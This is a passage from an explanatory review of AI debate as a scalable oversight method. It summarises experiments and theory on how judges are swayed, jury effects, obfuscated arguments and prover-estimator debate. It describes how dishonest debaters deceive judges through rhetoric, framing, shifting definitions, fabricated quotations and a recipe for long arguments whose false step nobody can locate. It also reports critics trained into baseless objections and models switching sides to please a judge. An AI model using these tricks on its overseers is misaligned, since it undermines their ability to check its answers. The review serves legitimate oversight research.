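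The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways. They made the speeches wordier, filled them with technical or legal language, added logical fallacies, or rearranged the material so that early information would anchor the judge's later impressions. They applied each change to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. They made two versions of each combination of change and side for each of the four original debates, which gave 68 debates including the originals.

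Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts towards the side with the rewritten speeches by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker's speeches were rewritten and 50% of the time when the opponent's were. The 8.6-point shift is about half of this gap because it measures the change from a debate with no rewriting.

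The experiment could not establish which kind of rhetoric was responsible. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness, but none was statistically significant, and there was no evidence that they differed. The wordier speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so some of their estimated effect may come from content rather than length.

The researchers had also selected the rewritten debates for their effect on models. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated the rewrite again. Ordinary wordy or jargon-filled speeches might therefore have less effect than these did.

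Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use these techniques and did not train them, so the experiment cannot show whether debaters would learn the techniques through training or how much further they would develop them. But the screening was a mild version of what training does, and the material that passed it influenced people. Training against a model judge could plausibly produce rhetoric that works on people too.

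A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were written in response to the original argument and weren't updated, so the opponent couldn't point out the new fallacy or explain the jargon. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can do that. Also, only one side used the rhetoric, whereas in self-play both sides would learn it. The result is good evidence that training would reward such rhetoric, but weaker evidence that verdicts would become less accurate.

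Few judges recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 30% correctly said which side was biased and 11% named the type of bias. Those who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the bias may have helped them resist it, or they may have been more likely to call a side biased after deciding against it.

Judges' accuracy also seemed to depend on what they focused on. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who discussed things such as motive or opportunity. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate.

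### Does it pay to speak first or last?

Accuracy varied more with speaking order in the detective debates. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. If the case against the culprit looked stronger in the first two stories, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect.

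A model judge had the opposite preference, favoring the second speaker, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in every pairing but one. The second speaker could answer everything its opponent had said in that round, and the opponent had no chance to answer the final speech.

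These results suggest that no single speaking order avoids bias with every judge. In assigned-side debates, experimenters can have both debaters write at the same time and show the judge the speeches in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in another part of the experiment. Experimenters cannot fully apply this solution to proposer-critic debates, because a critique must follow the proposal it criticises.

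### Debaters that know what the judge thinks

Carro and colleagues first measured a model's opinion by asking it each question five times and then rewording the question. Before the debates in which the models spoke in turn, they described a judge who was likely to hold the opposite opinion and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but they seldom switched without the description.

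In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers. If a debater can guess the judge's opinion, its safest choice may be the answer the judge wants to hear, and if both debaters choose that answer, neither will argue against it. Assigning sides prevents this but makes one debater defend a wrong answer.

The judge described to the models never took part. The real judge was told to be objective and had no assigned personality, so a model that changed sides was often defending a view that it, and possibly the judge, rejected. If the model that chose its side also spoke first, its opponent would often have had the more agreeable position, which could explain some of the second speaker's advantage.

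The judge's own opinions strongly influenced its decisions. For a given question, the judge chose the same side in roughly 85% of the debates, regardless of which models were arguing. All four debaters won more often when they defended what they believed, which is the finding in the paper's title. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But language models often share opinions, so the judge may have just agreed with the debaters' sincere positions.

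Another of their results makes this explanation more likely. A separate model compared individual arguments without being told what the debater believed. It rated the arguments that debaters made against their own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and more attacking, yet these arguments lost more often. If they were better written, something other than their quality must have counted against them, and the judge's prior opinion is an obvious candidate.

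The more combative arguments did worse, which is also mild evidence against Moulton's claim that forceful attack passes for competence. Moral dilemmas are closer to philosophy than the mathematics, code and reading comprehension tasks in the training experiments are. However, these debaters weren't trained to win, and because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, nobody can say whether the judge's opinions led it to the right or wrong verdict.

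### Judges with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied prior beliefs on a topic with known answers. The study recruited 34 people who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Each person judged specific claims as true or false, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant that was right about half the time. The models had scientific sources to cite.

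| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper reports the greatest benefit for mainstream judges, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points.

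Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up right answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 40% of the time. In a debate, an opponent would have given these judges reasons to keep it.

Debate was less successful at correcting confident mistakes. Judges who began with a wrong answer changed to the right one after a debate 62% of the time if their confidence was low, but only 33% of the time if it was high. The sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as the mainstream ones, so their general beliefs about the pandemic had little effect on their initial answers to these claims. This made the experiment a fairly easy test of whether debate can overcome prejudice.

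*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shares some researchers with the study on moral dilemmas, but its experiment tied the general belief more closely to the question. It used scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on them. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with the false general belief. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

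People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read debates. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison slightly favors debate because the group that read debates started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests.

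The results for model judges were mixed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges probably knew the facts already, so a debate could confuse them but do little to help.

The researchers also instructed the model judges to hold a general belief that was either true or false. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%, but it was still usually wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a model may keep to an assigned view because it is following instructions, rather than out of the stubbornness a person might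 show.

Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results when they gave GPT-4o judges the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate when the debaters knew the judge's beliefs, and 77.3% of the time when they did not. GPT-4o without a personality was right 69.8% of the time. Knowing the judge's beliefs therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy when debaters could not choose their sides, although these debaters had not been trained to use that knowledge.

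Some prior beliefs are about the AI rather than the topic. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. After researching the answers online, people became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A judge who expects an AI to be right would favour the proposer, just as a judge who accepts criticism without checking it favours the critic. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who could consult a model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a single argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The researchers did not test longer debates.

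### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. As Carro and colleagues (2026) summarise their reasoning, juries might reduce this danger if the members do not all make the same mistakes. UK AISI, in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, also asks whether it would help to pool verdicts, give more weight to confident judges or let judges talk to one another first.

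The members of a jury need to make different errors. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. If all seven make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than one judge. If a debater lowers each judge's accuracy to 40% and the errors are still independent, the majority is right only 29% of the time. A jury therefore magnifies a bias that affects most of its members, and it helps only if a trick that works on some of them fails on the rest.

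In the 2026 experiment, the researchers formed small groups after the fact by combining verdicts that people had given separately. Majority votes in these groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised accuracy to 45.8% before the debates and 65.3% after them, and the second figure was the highest final accuracy of any procedure with human judges.

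Most of this improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debates, so a simple majority vote added only about one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence added about four. The gain also looks large partly because the groups started so low. When individuals are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is wrong even more often.

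Discussing the debates with one another did not make human judges more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed the debates with two language models improved by about 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experiments with model judges used panels of three or seven. In one panel, one more judge was assigned the true belief than the false one, and in another the reverse. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer during discussion.

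In the three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, and judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7% of the time. In the seven-judge panels, these figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Judges in a correct minority changed their answers more often than those in a wrong minority, even though they were more confident on average.

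The researchers suggest that the false positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also suggest that the instructions may have fixed the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. Because these beliefs were artificial, the result is weak evidence about how well truth does in discussion generally.

Mixed panels combined five models from three companies and gave the judges varied personal backgrounds. With seven judges, members of a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, while members of a wrong minority adopted it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate. With three judges, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

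This gives limited support to the case for diverse juries. The mixed panels differed in both models and backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. It also did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, although identical judges did better that way. More importantly, none of the panels faced debaters trained to persuade them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata were worried about the worst claims a dishonest debater could get a jury to accept, but the debaters in this experiment defended claims that the experimenters had written. A debater trained against a mixed jury might learn to combine several tricks in one speech, each aimed at different members, and it would need to persuade only a majority.

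## Can a debater win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate?

A dishonest debater can win even when the judge has no biases. Debate relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell, and refuting an argument usually means pointing to the false step. But if an argument is long enough, both debaters may know its conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument. The problem closely parallels Moulton's complaint about testing isolated points instead of whole positions.

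### Physics debates between people

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, found the problem while testing debate on people at OpenAI. *Writeup*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the first experiments, from the second half of 2019, in which people who understood a topic well debated it before a judge who did not. The team reasoned that if no set of rules could get honest answers out of a human expert, none was likely to work with an AI of superhuman expertise.

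The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little calculation. One is about whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same amount. One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means, honest or not.

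The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They aimed this high because debate should, in theory, give honesty a systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline would not show that it does. Early debates fell well short. Judges recruited online often rushed, but debates also failed with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

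One reason was that dishonest debaters dodged questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. To prevent this, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to specific claims the other had made, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the whole debate on its final round, which was meant to be about something narrow enough to settle.

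Short claims made it easier to shift definitions. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not, and only an increase in the total would make the tub overflow. The debater could switch between these meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack. Consistent answers fix the meaning, and the questioner can show the judge any contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

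Dishonest debaters also misled the judge through framing, making claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. This left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had said. An honest debater could dispute that question and explain why the true claims were misleading.

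### A hundred steps and one mistake

These rules help an honest debater point the judge to a false step, but only if the debater knows which step is false. Cross-examination, for example, makes a dishonest debater commit to a precise argument, but it doesn't show the opponent where that argument fails.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and one is false. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. The judge has time to check five steps. If the honest debater picks them at random, there is a 95% chance that all five are true. The judge would have to check 90 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the false one.

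The honest debater can still object that there must be a mistake somewhere. The objection is correct, but a dishonest debater can make it just as easily against a sound argument of the same length. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it, another who disputes it, and (almost always) five steps that check out. If half of such arguments are sound, five successful checks raise the probability that this one is sound only from 50% to about 51%.

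A judge who dismisses the objection unless the debater can point to the mistake accepts every sound argument, but also 95% of the flawed ones, and so is right 52.5% of the time. Training against this judge would reward debaters for building obfuscated arguments. A judge who always upholds the objection rejects every argument, sound or flawed, and is right 50% of the time. Training would then reward debaters for making the same objection to everything, since they could defeat any long argument without reading it.

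The judge in this example lacks only time. It makes no mistakes about the steps it reads and isn't biased toward a confident tone, the last speaker or a familiar answer. Removing a judge's biases would therefore not solve the problem, and a jury would help only by checking more steps. Seven judges who each checked five steps, with no overlap, would find the mistake 35% of the time.

A long argument can be safe if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least 30 of the 100 steps had to be false for the conclusion to fail, five random checks of a flawed argument would find a false step at least 84% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in a debate only if random checks would probably expose a fatal flaw, either because the argument is fairly small or because it fails only when many steps are wrong. They thought that many important decisions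 could not be justified by arguments of this kind.

### Building an argument without knowing its flaw

A dishonest debater does not have to know where the flaw in its own argument is. Barnes and Christiano demonstrate this with formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A is true, F is true." In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and the debater need not know which.

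The debater can then defend each assertion with two more, built in the same way. A true assertion produces two true ones, and a false assertion produces one true and one false. After seven rounds, the argument has 128 assertions, and exactly one is false.

For ordinary questions the recipe is looser. The debater looks for a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The claim should also support the answer and sound like something an honest person would say. The debater asserts the claim, then repeats the process. Either the answer turns out to be right, or the debater accumulates so many plausible false claims that almost anything follows from them.

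Factoring large numbers provides another example. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, even when nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can claim that it has no factors below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. The prime-counting game in the original proposal avoids this problem by assuming that Bob can always tell which half of the range has the wrong count.

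Barnes and Christiano doubted that the trick with factors would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in the proof of the quick test would be much easier to spot. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the mistakes without checking every step.

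Honest arguments about physics could look much the same. One about icebergs had more than 20 claims before a single branch reached something simple enough to judge. In some honest arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will not, without being able to prove it to a layperson. Moulton drew a similar distinction between reaching a conclusion and defending it. In debate, an expert who knows the answer from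 experience has to build a second, longer argument for the judge, and may not be able to find the mistakes in arguments of that form.

The evidence for the problem comes from a small group of people who debated a few questions many times and changed the rules as they went. It is good evidence that obfuscation can happen, but it provides no estimate of how often it succeeds. Barnes also said the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden mistakes.

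### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which a debater can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the mistake. One model, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer down into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The game goes as follows:

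1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
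4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the next round repeats the process with it.
6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the ruling, and in which direction.

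The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The stakes grow each round, so an honest prover that eventually catches the estimator in an error recovers all its earlier losses.

The argument with one false step in 100 shows why the estimator no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prover presents all 100 steps in a single round. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%, and adds that exactly one step is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. The prover then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, the prover gains 0.01. If the step is false, it loses 0.99. On average it gains nothing, and it has also missed the reward for its original answer. It could do better only if it could guess which step is false more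 accurately than chance.

If all 100 steps are true, the estimator can give exactly the same figures. The prover now gains 0.01 every time, because whichever step it picks is true. Whether this is enough to discourage the estimator from rejecting sound arguments depends on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if

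probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε and however the errors are related. A low ρ means that the conclusion can withstand small errors. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. In the 100-step argument, a single error is enough. If that error is equally likely to be anywhere, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to be, so ρ is 100.

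The designers must choose ρ in advance because it sets the rewards. With one round of subclaims, the reward for the prover's original answer is at most 1/ρ². If ρ is 4, this maximum is 0.0625. An estimator that falsely rejects the sound 100-step argument saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.01 at the end, so it scores higher by rejecting the argument. If ρ is 100, rejecting the argument no longer raises its score, but the maximum reward for a correct answer shrinks to 0.0001, and training would need a very large number of debates to detect such a small difference.

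The paper proves two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover receives at least a known minimum reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable enough. The second is that for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that often lies therefore receives less than one that tells the truth. The second guarantee does not require stability, so the protocol remains safe when arguments are fragile, but it may reject fragile arguments even when they are sound, as would a judge who always agreed that there must be a mistake somewhere.

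Mathematical proofs are often fragile because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using their protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and having debaters put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can check.

The guarantees also have practical limits. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers at every stage, which would take an infeasible amount of computation, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. The estimator's workload also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to reach 100 steps through several rounds of a few subclaims each. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects this.

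*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the original version more informally. In the comments, Irving adds that the prover and the estimator need similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could work through arguments that the estimator could not assess.

### What Barnes doubts

In a comment on the same post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, and the honest arguments in the physics debates were often like this. Barnes had originally asked how to tell these honest arguments from dishonest ones, and said the new protocol did not solve the original examples.

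Barnes was also unsure how common the problem is. It may be hard to construct obfuscated arguments for most claims, in which case the recipe in *Debate update* would not work in general. Or honest debaters may usually have a short, stable argument, and those in the physics debates may have failed to look for enough independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposed studying this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof.

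Later experiments have not settled whether debaters can win with arguments whose flaws nobody can locate. Irving wrote that experiments since the original paper were too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and Barnes agreed. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require that they reach the right answer with very high reliability. Most researchers instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many debates and so leaves few resources to examine each one in depth. For example, debate could improve accuracy by a few percentage points on questions about short stories even if a dishonest strategy would nearly always work on longer arguments.

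### Training models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. The questions were multiple-choice and covered long passages from QuALITY, a dataset used in several earlier debate experiments. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks settled each final claim.

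Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. The estimator learned after every iteration by reducing its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth. For example, a probability of 0.8 scored 0.04 if the claim was true and 0.64 if it was false. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth iteration, so it had only about 20 updates.

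Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou compare their results with the assumptions behind the theory:

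| The theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | They varied widely and did not consistently improve |
| The prover's arguments are stable | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each player responds well to the other | The prover barely changed |
| The final judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

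In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator put every probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

The experiment does not establish Guan and Hou's conclusion that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The models struggled to write coherent subclaims at all, and the prover hardly changed over 20 updates, so its incentives had little chance to affect it. The training also departed from the theory, because the estimator learned from correctness labels for individual subclaims, while the protocol is meant to need a trusted judge's ruling only on the last one.

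Guan and Hou's experiment also did not test obfuscation. They kept the debates shallow to save computing power, planted no hidden mistakes and did not measure whether the prover was hiding any. They recommend testing obfuscation only after the basic training works, with long chains of subclaims, hidden flaws and some branches that are much harder to check than others.

### Has training produced obfuscation?

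No published study appears to have found trained AI debaters discovering obfuscation on their own. The human debaters at OpenAI did, but they were intelligent people trying hard to defend wrong answers about physics. The tricks Kenton and colleagues describe in their models, such as fabricated quotations, are cruder, and a careful reader can spot them by comparing the speeches with the problem.

This is only weak evidence that training would not produce obfuscation. Debaters had no need to learn an elaborate trick while a made-up quotation could still win votes. The debates also concerned solutions to competition problems, many of which the standard judge could solve alone, so a false step was harder to hide than in a long scientific argument. If a judge detected every bluff, bluffing would stop working, and obfuscation might become one of the easier ways left to defend a wrong answer.

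The opposite failure, in which a judge gives in to objections against correct work, has already appeared in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

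## Does debate reward finding faults more than building answers?

A critic may attack correct work because its incentives favor doing so. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. both set the critic's reward to 1 minus the proposer's, so the critic gained even when the judge rejected a correct proposal.

### The critic's pay

Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time when the critic agrees with it and 60% of the time when the critic raises a baseless objection. If the critic gets a reward of 1 whenever the judge rejects the answer, it averages 0.1 by agreeing honestly and 0.4 by inventing a fault. Training therefore makes honest agreement rarer, as it did in the DeepMind experiment.

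The effect on the proposer also depends on how often the judge accepts wrong answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all proposals are right, and that the judge accepts wrong ones 70% of the time when nobody objects and 20% of the time after a valid objection.

| Critic's behaviour | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Critic's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
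| Agrees with everything | 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Objects to everything | 60% | 20% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 90% | 20% | 85% | 0.45 |

The critic gets the most reward by objecting to every answer, although an honest critic would help the judge most. In this example, constant objection is still better than none. A right answer is 20 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one without objections and 40 points more likely with them, so the proposer has more to gain from being right. This benefit disappears if baseless objections become so convincing that the judge accepts right answers only 20% of the time, the same rate as wrong ones.

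The incentive changes if the critic has to judge whether the answer is right, and scores 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for an incorrect one. If the critic assigns probability p to the answer being right, its expected score is p for agreeing and 1 − p for objecting, so it should object only when p is below 1/2. Under the original rule, it should object even when p is 1.

Rewarding the critic for correct assessments requires an answer key. Without one, designers could reward it for matching the judge's verdict. With the numbers above, the critic would earn 0.9 by agreeing with a right answer and 0.4 by objecting to it, so it would stop objecting to right answers. It would still object to wrong answers, since that would earn 0.8 and agreeing would earn 0.7. But if the critic's approval reassured the judge enough to raise acceptance of wrong answers to 85%, the critic would earn more by approving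 them.

Designers could also deduct a fixed amount from the critic's reward for each objection. In the example, a baseless objection gains the critic 0.3 and a valid one 0.5, so deducting 0.4 would make only valid objections worthwhile. Designers would need to know roughly how well each kind of objection works, and the right deduction would change as the critic became more persuasive.

### What assigned sides exclude

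When debaters are assigned opposing sides, both have a reason to keep arguing. Conceding a point helps the opponent, and a debater that comes to think its opponent is right still has to argue against it.

The rules also prevent debaters from combining two partly right answers. In the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3, one debater has to defend 83, which comes from counting the multiples correctly but ignoring the overlap. The other has to defend 68, which comes from subtracting the overlap but counting 34 multiples of 3 instead of 33. Together they know enough to reach the right answer, 67, but neither can win by proposing it because the judge can choose only 83 or 68.

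Experimenters can avoid this problem by including the right answer, but nobody can guarantee that when the answer isn't known. For example, two rival positions in philosophy might each be partly right, and a debate between them would reward neither side for working out how the positions fit together.

Letting the critic agree removes only some of these restrictions. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic could accept the proposer's answer, but it took a position before the speeches began, and neither side could switch afterwards.

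### One model builds and another tests

A defender of debate can reply that the critic does not need to build anything, just as a software tester can improve a program without being able to write it. The proposer builds an answer, the critic tests it, and the developers use only the proposer after training. An unpleasant critic would therefore do no harm if its attacks led to better proposals.

This division of labour works if the judge can use the criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested this with untrained critics on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings. In one of those three, the gain shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt.

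The judge improved mostly at identifying wrong answers. Its F1 score for wrong proposals rose by 21 to 25 points in the successful pairings, while its score for right ones rose by only 4 to 7. The critic could show the judge an input on which a program failed, or a puzzle example that contradicted the proposed rule. The paper describes the critic as "less a second solver than a falsification mechanism." Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more text.

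Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer a more serious error in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards flawed reasoning rather than only withholding a reward. But rejecting a right answer can also do harm under the algorithm that Wells and colleagues used, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts a wrong attempt and rejects a right one, training makes the right one less likely.

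One pairing was an exception to the general pattern. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was too sceptical when it assessed proposals alone, and the largest effect of adding a critic was that it accepted more correct answers. A critic that is free to agree can therefore help correct answers get accepted.

Debate helped only where the critic classified answers better than the judge and the judge checked its criticism. In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, so debate mainly passed the critic's assessment on to the judge. In the other two pairings, the critic classified answers almost no better than the judge. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

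The researchers measured checking by reviewing transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 91% of full debates. In one unsuccessful pairing, it did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. Both may be signs of more capable models, since the successful pairings were also the most capable.

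In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. But the proposer could use its rebuttal only to defend its answer, not correct it, so the result is weak evidence about exchanges in which a model can revise its work. The researchers add that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

### Paying only for real faults

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic that was rewarded only when an outside check confirmed its objection. One model writes a short biography, and the critic flags a statement as false. An automatic fact-checker then compares the statement with Wikipedia. If the statement is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

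The method treats a biography as correct only if every statement in it is true, which means that its score is that of its worst statement:

score = min R(biography, statement) over all statements

Here R is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Checking every statement takes a lot of work, so the critic's job is to find the one most likely to be false.

Training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89% in eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters. Training that instead checked every fact reached 87% and used almost six times as many checks. Most of the improvement came from removing errors. The average number of wrong facts per biography fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while the number of correct facts rose only from 22.5 to 24.3.

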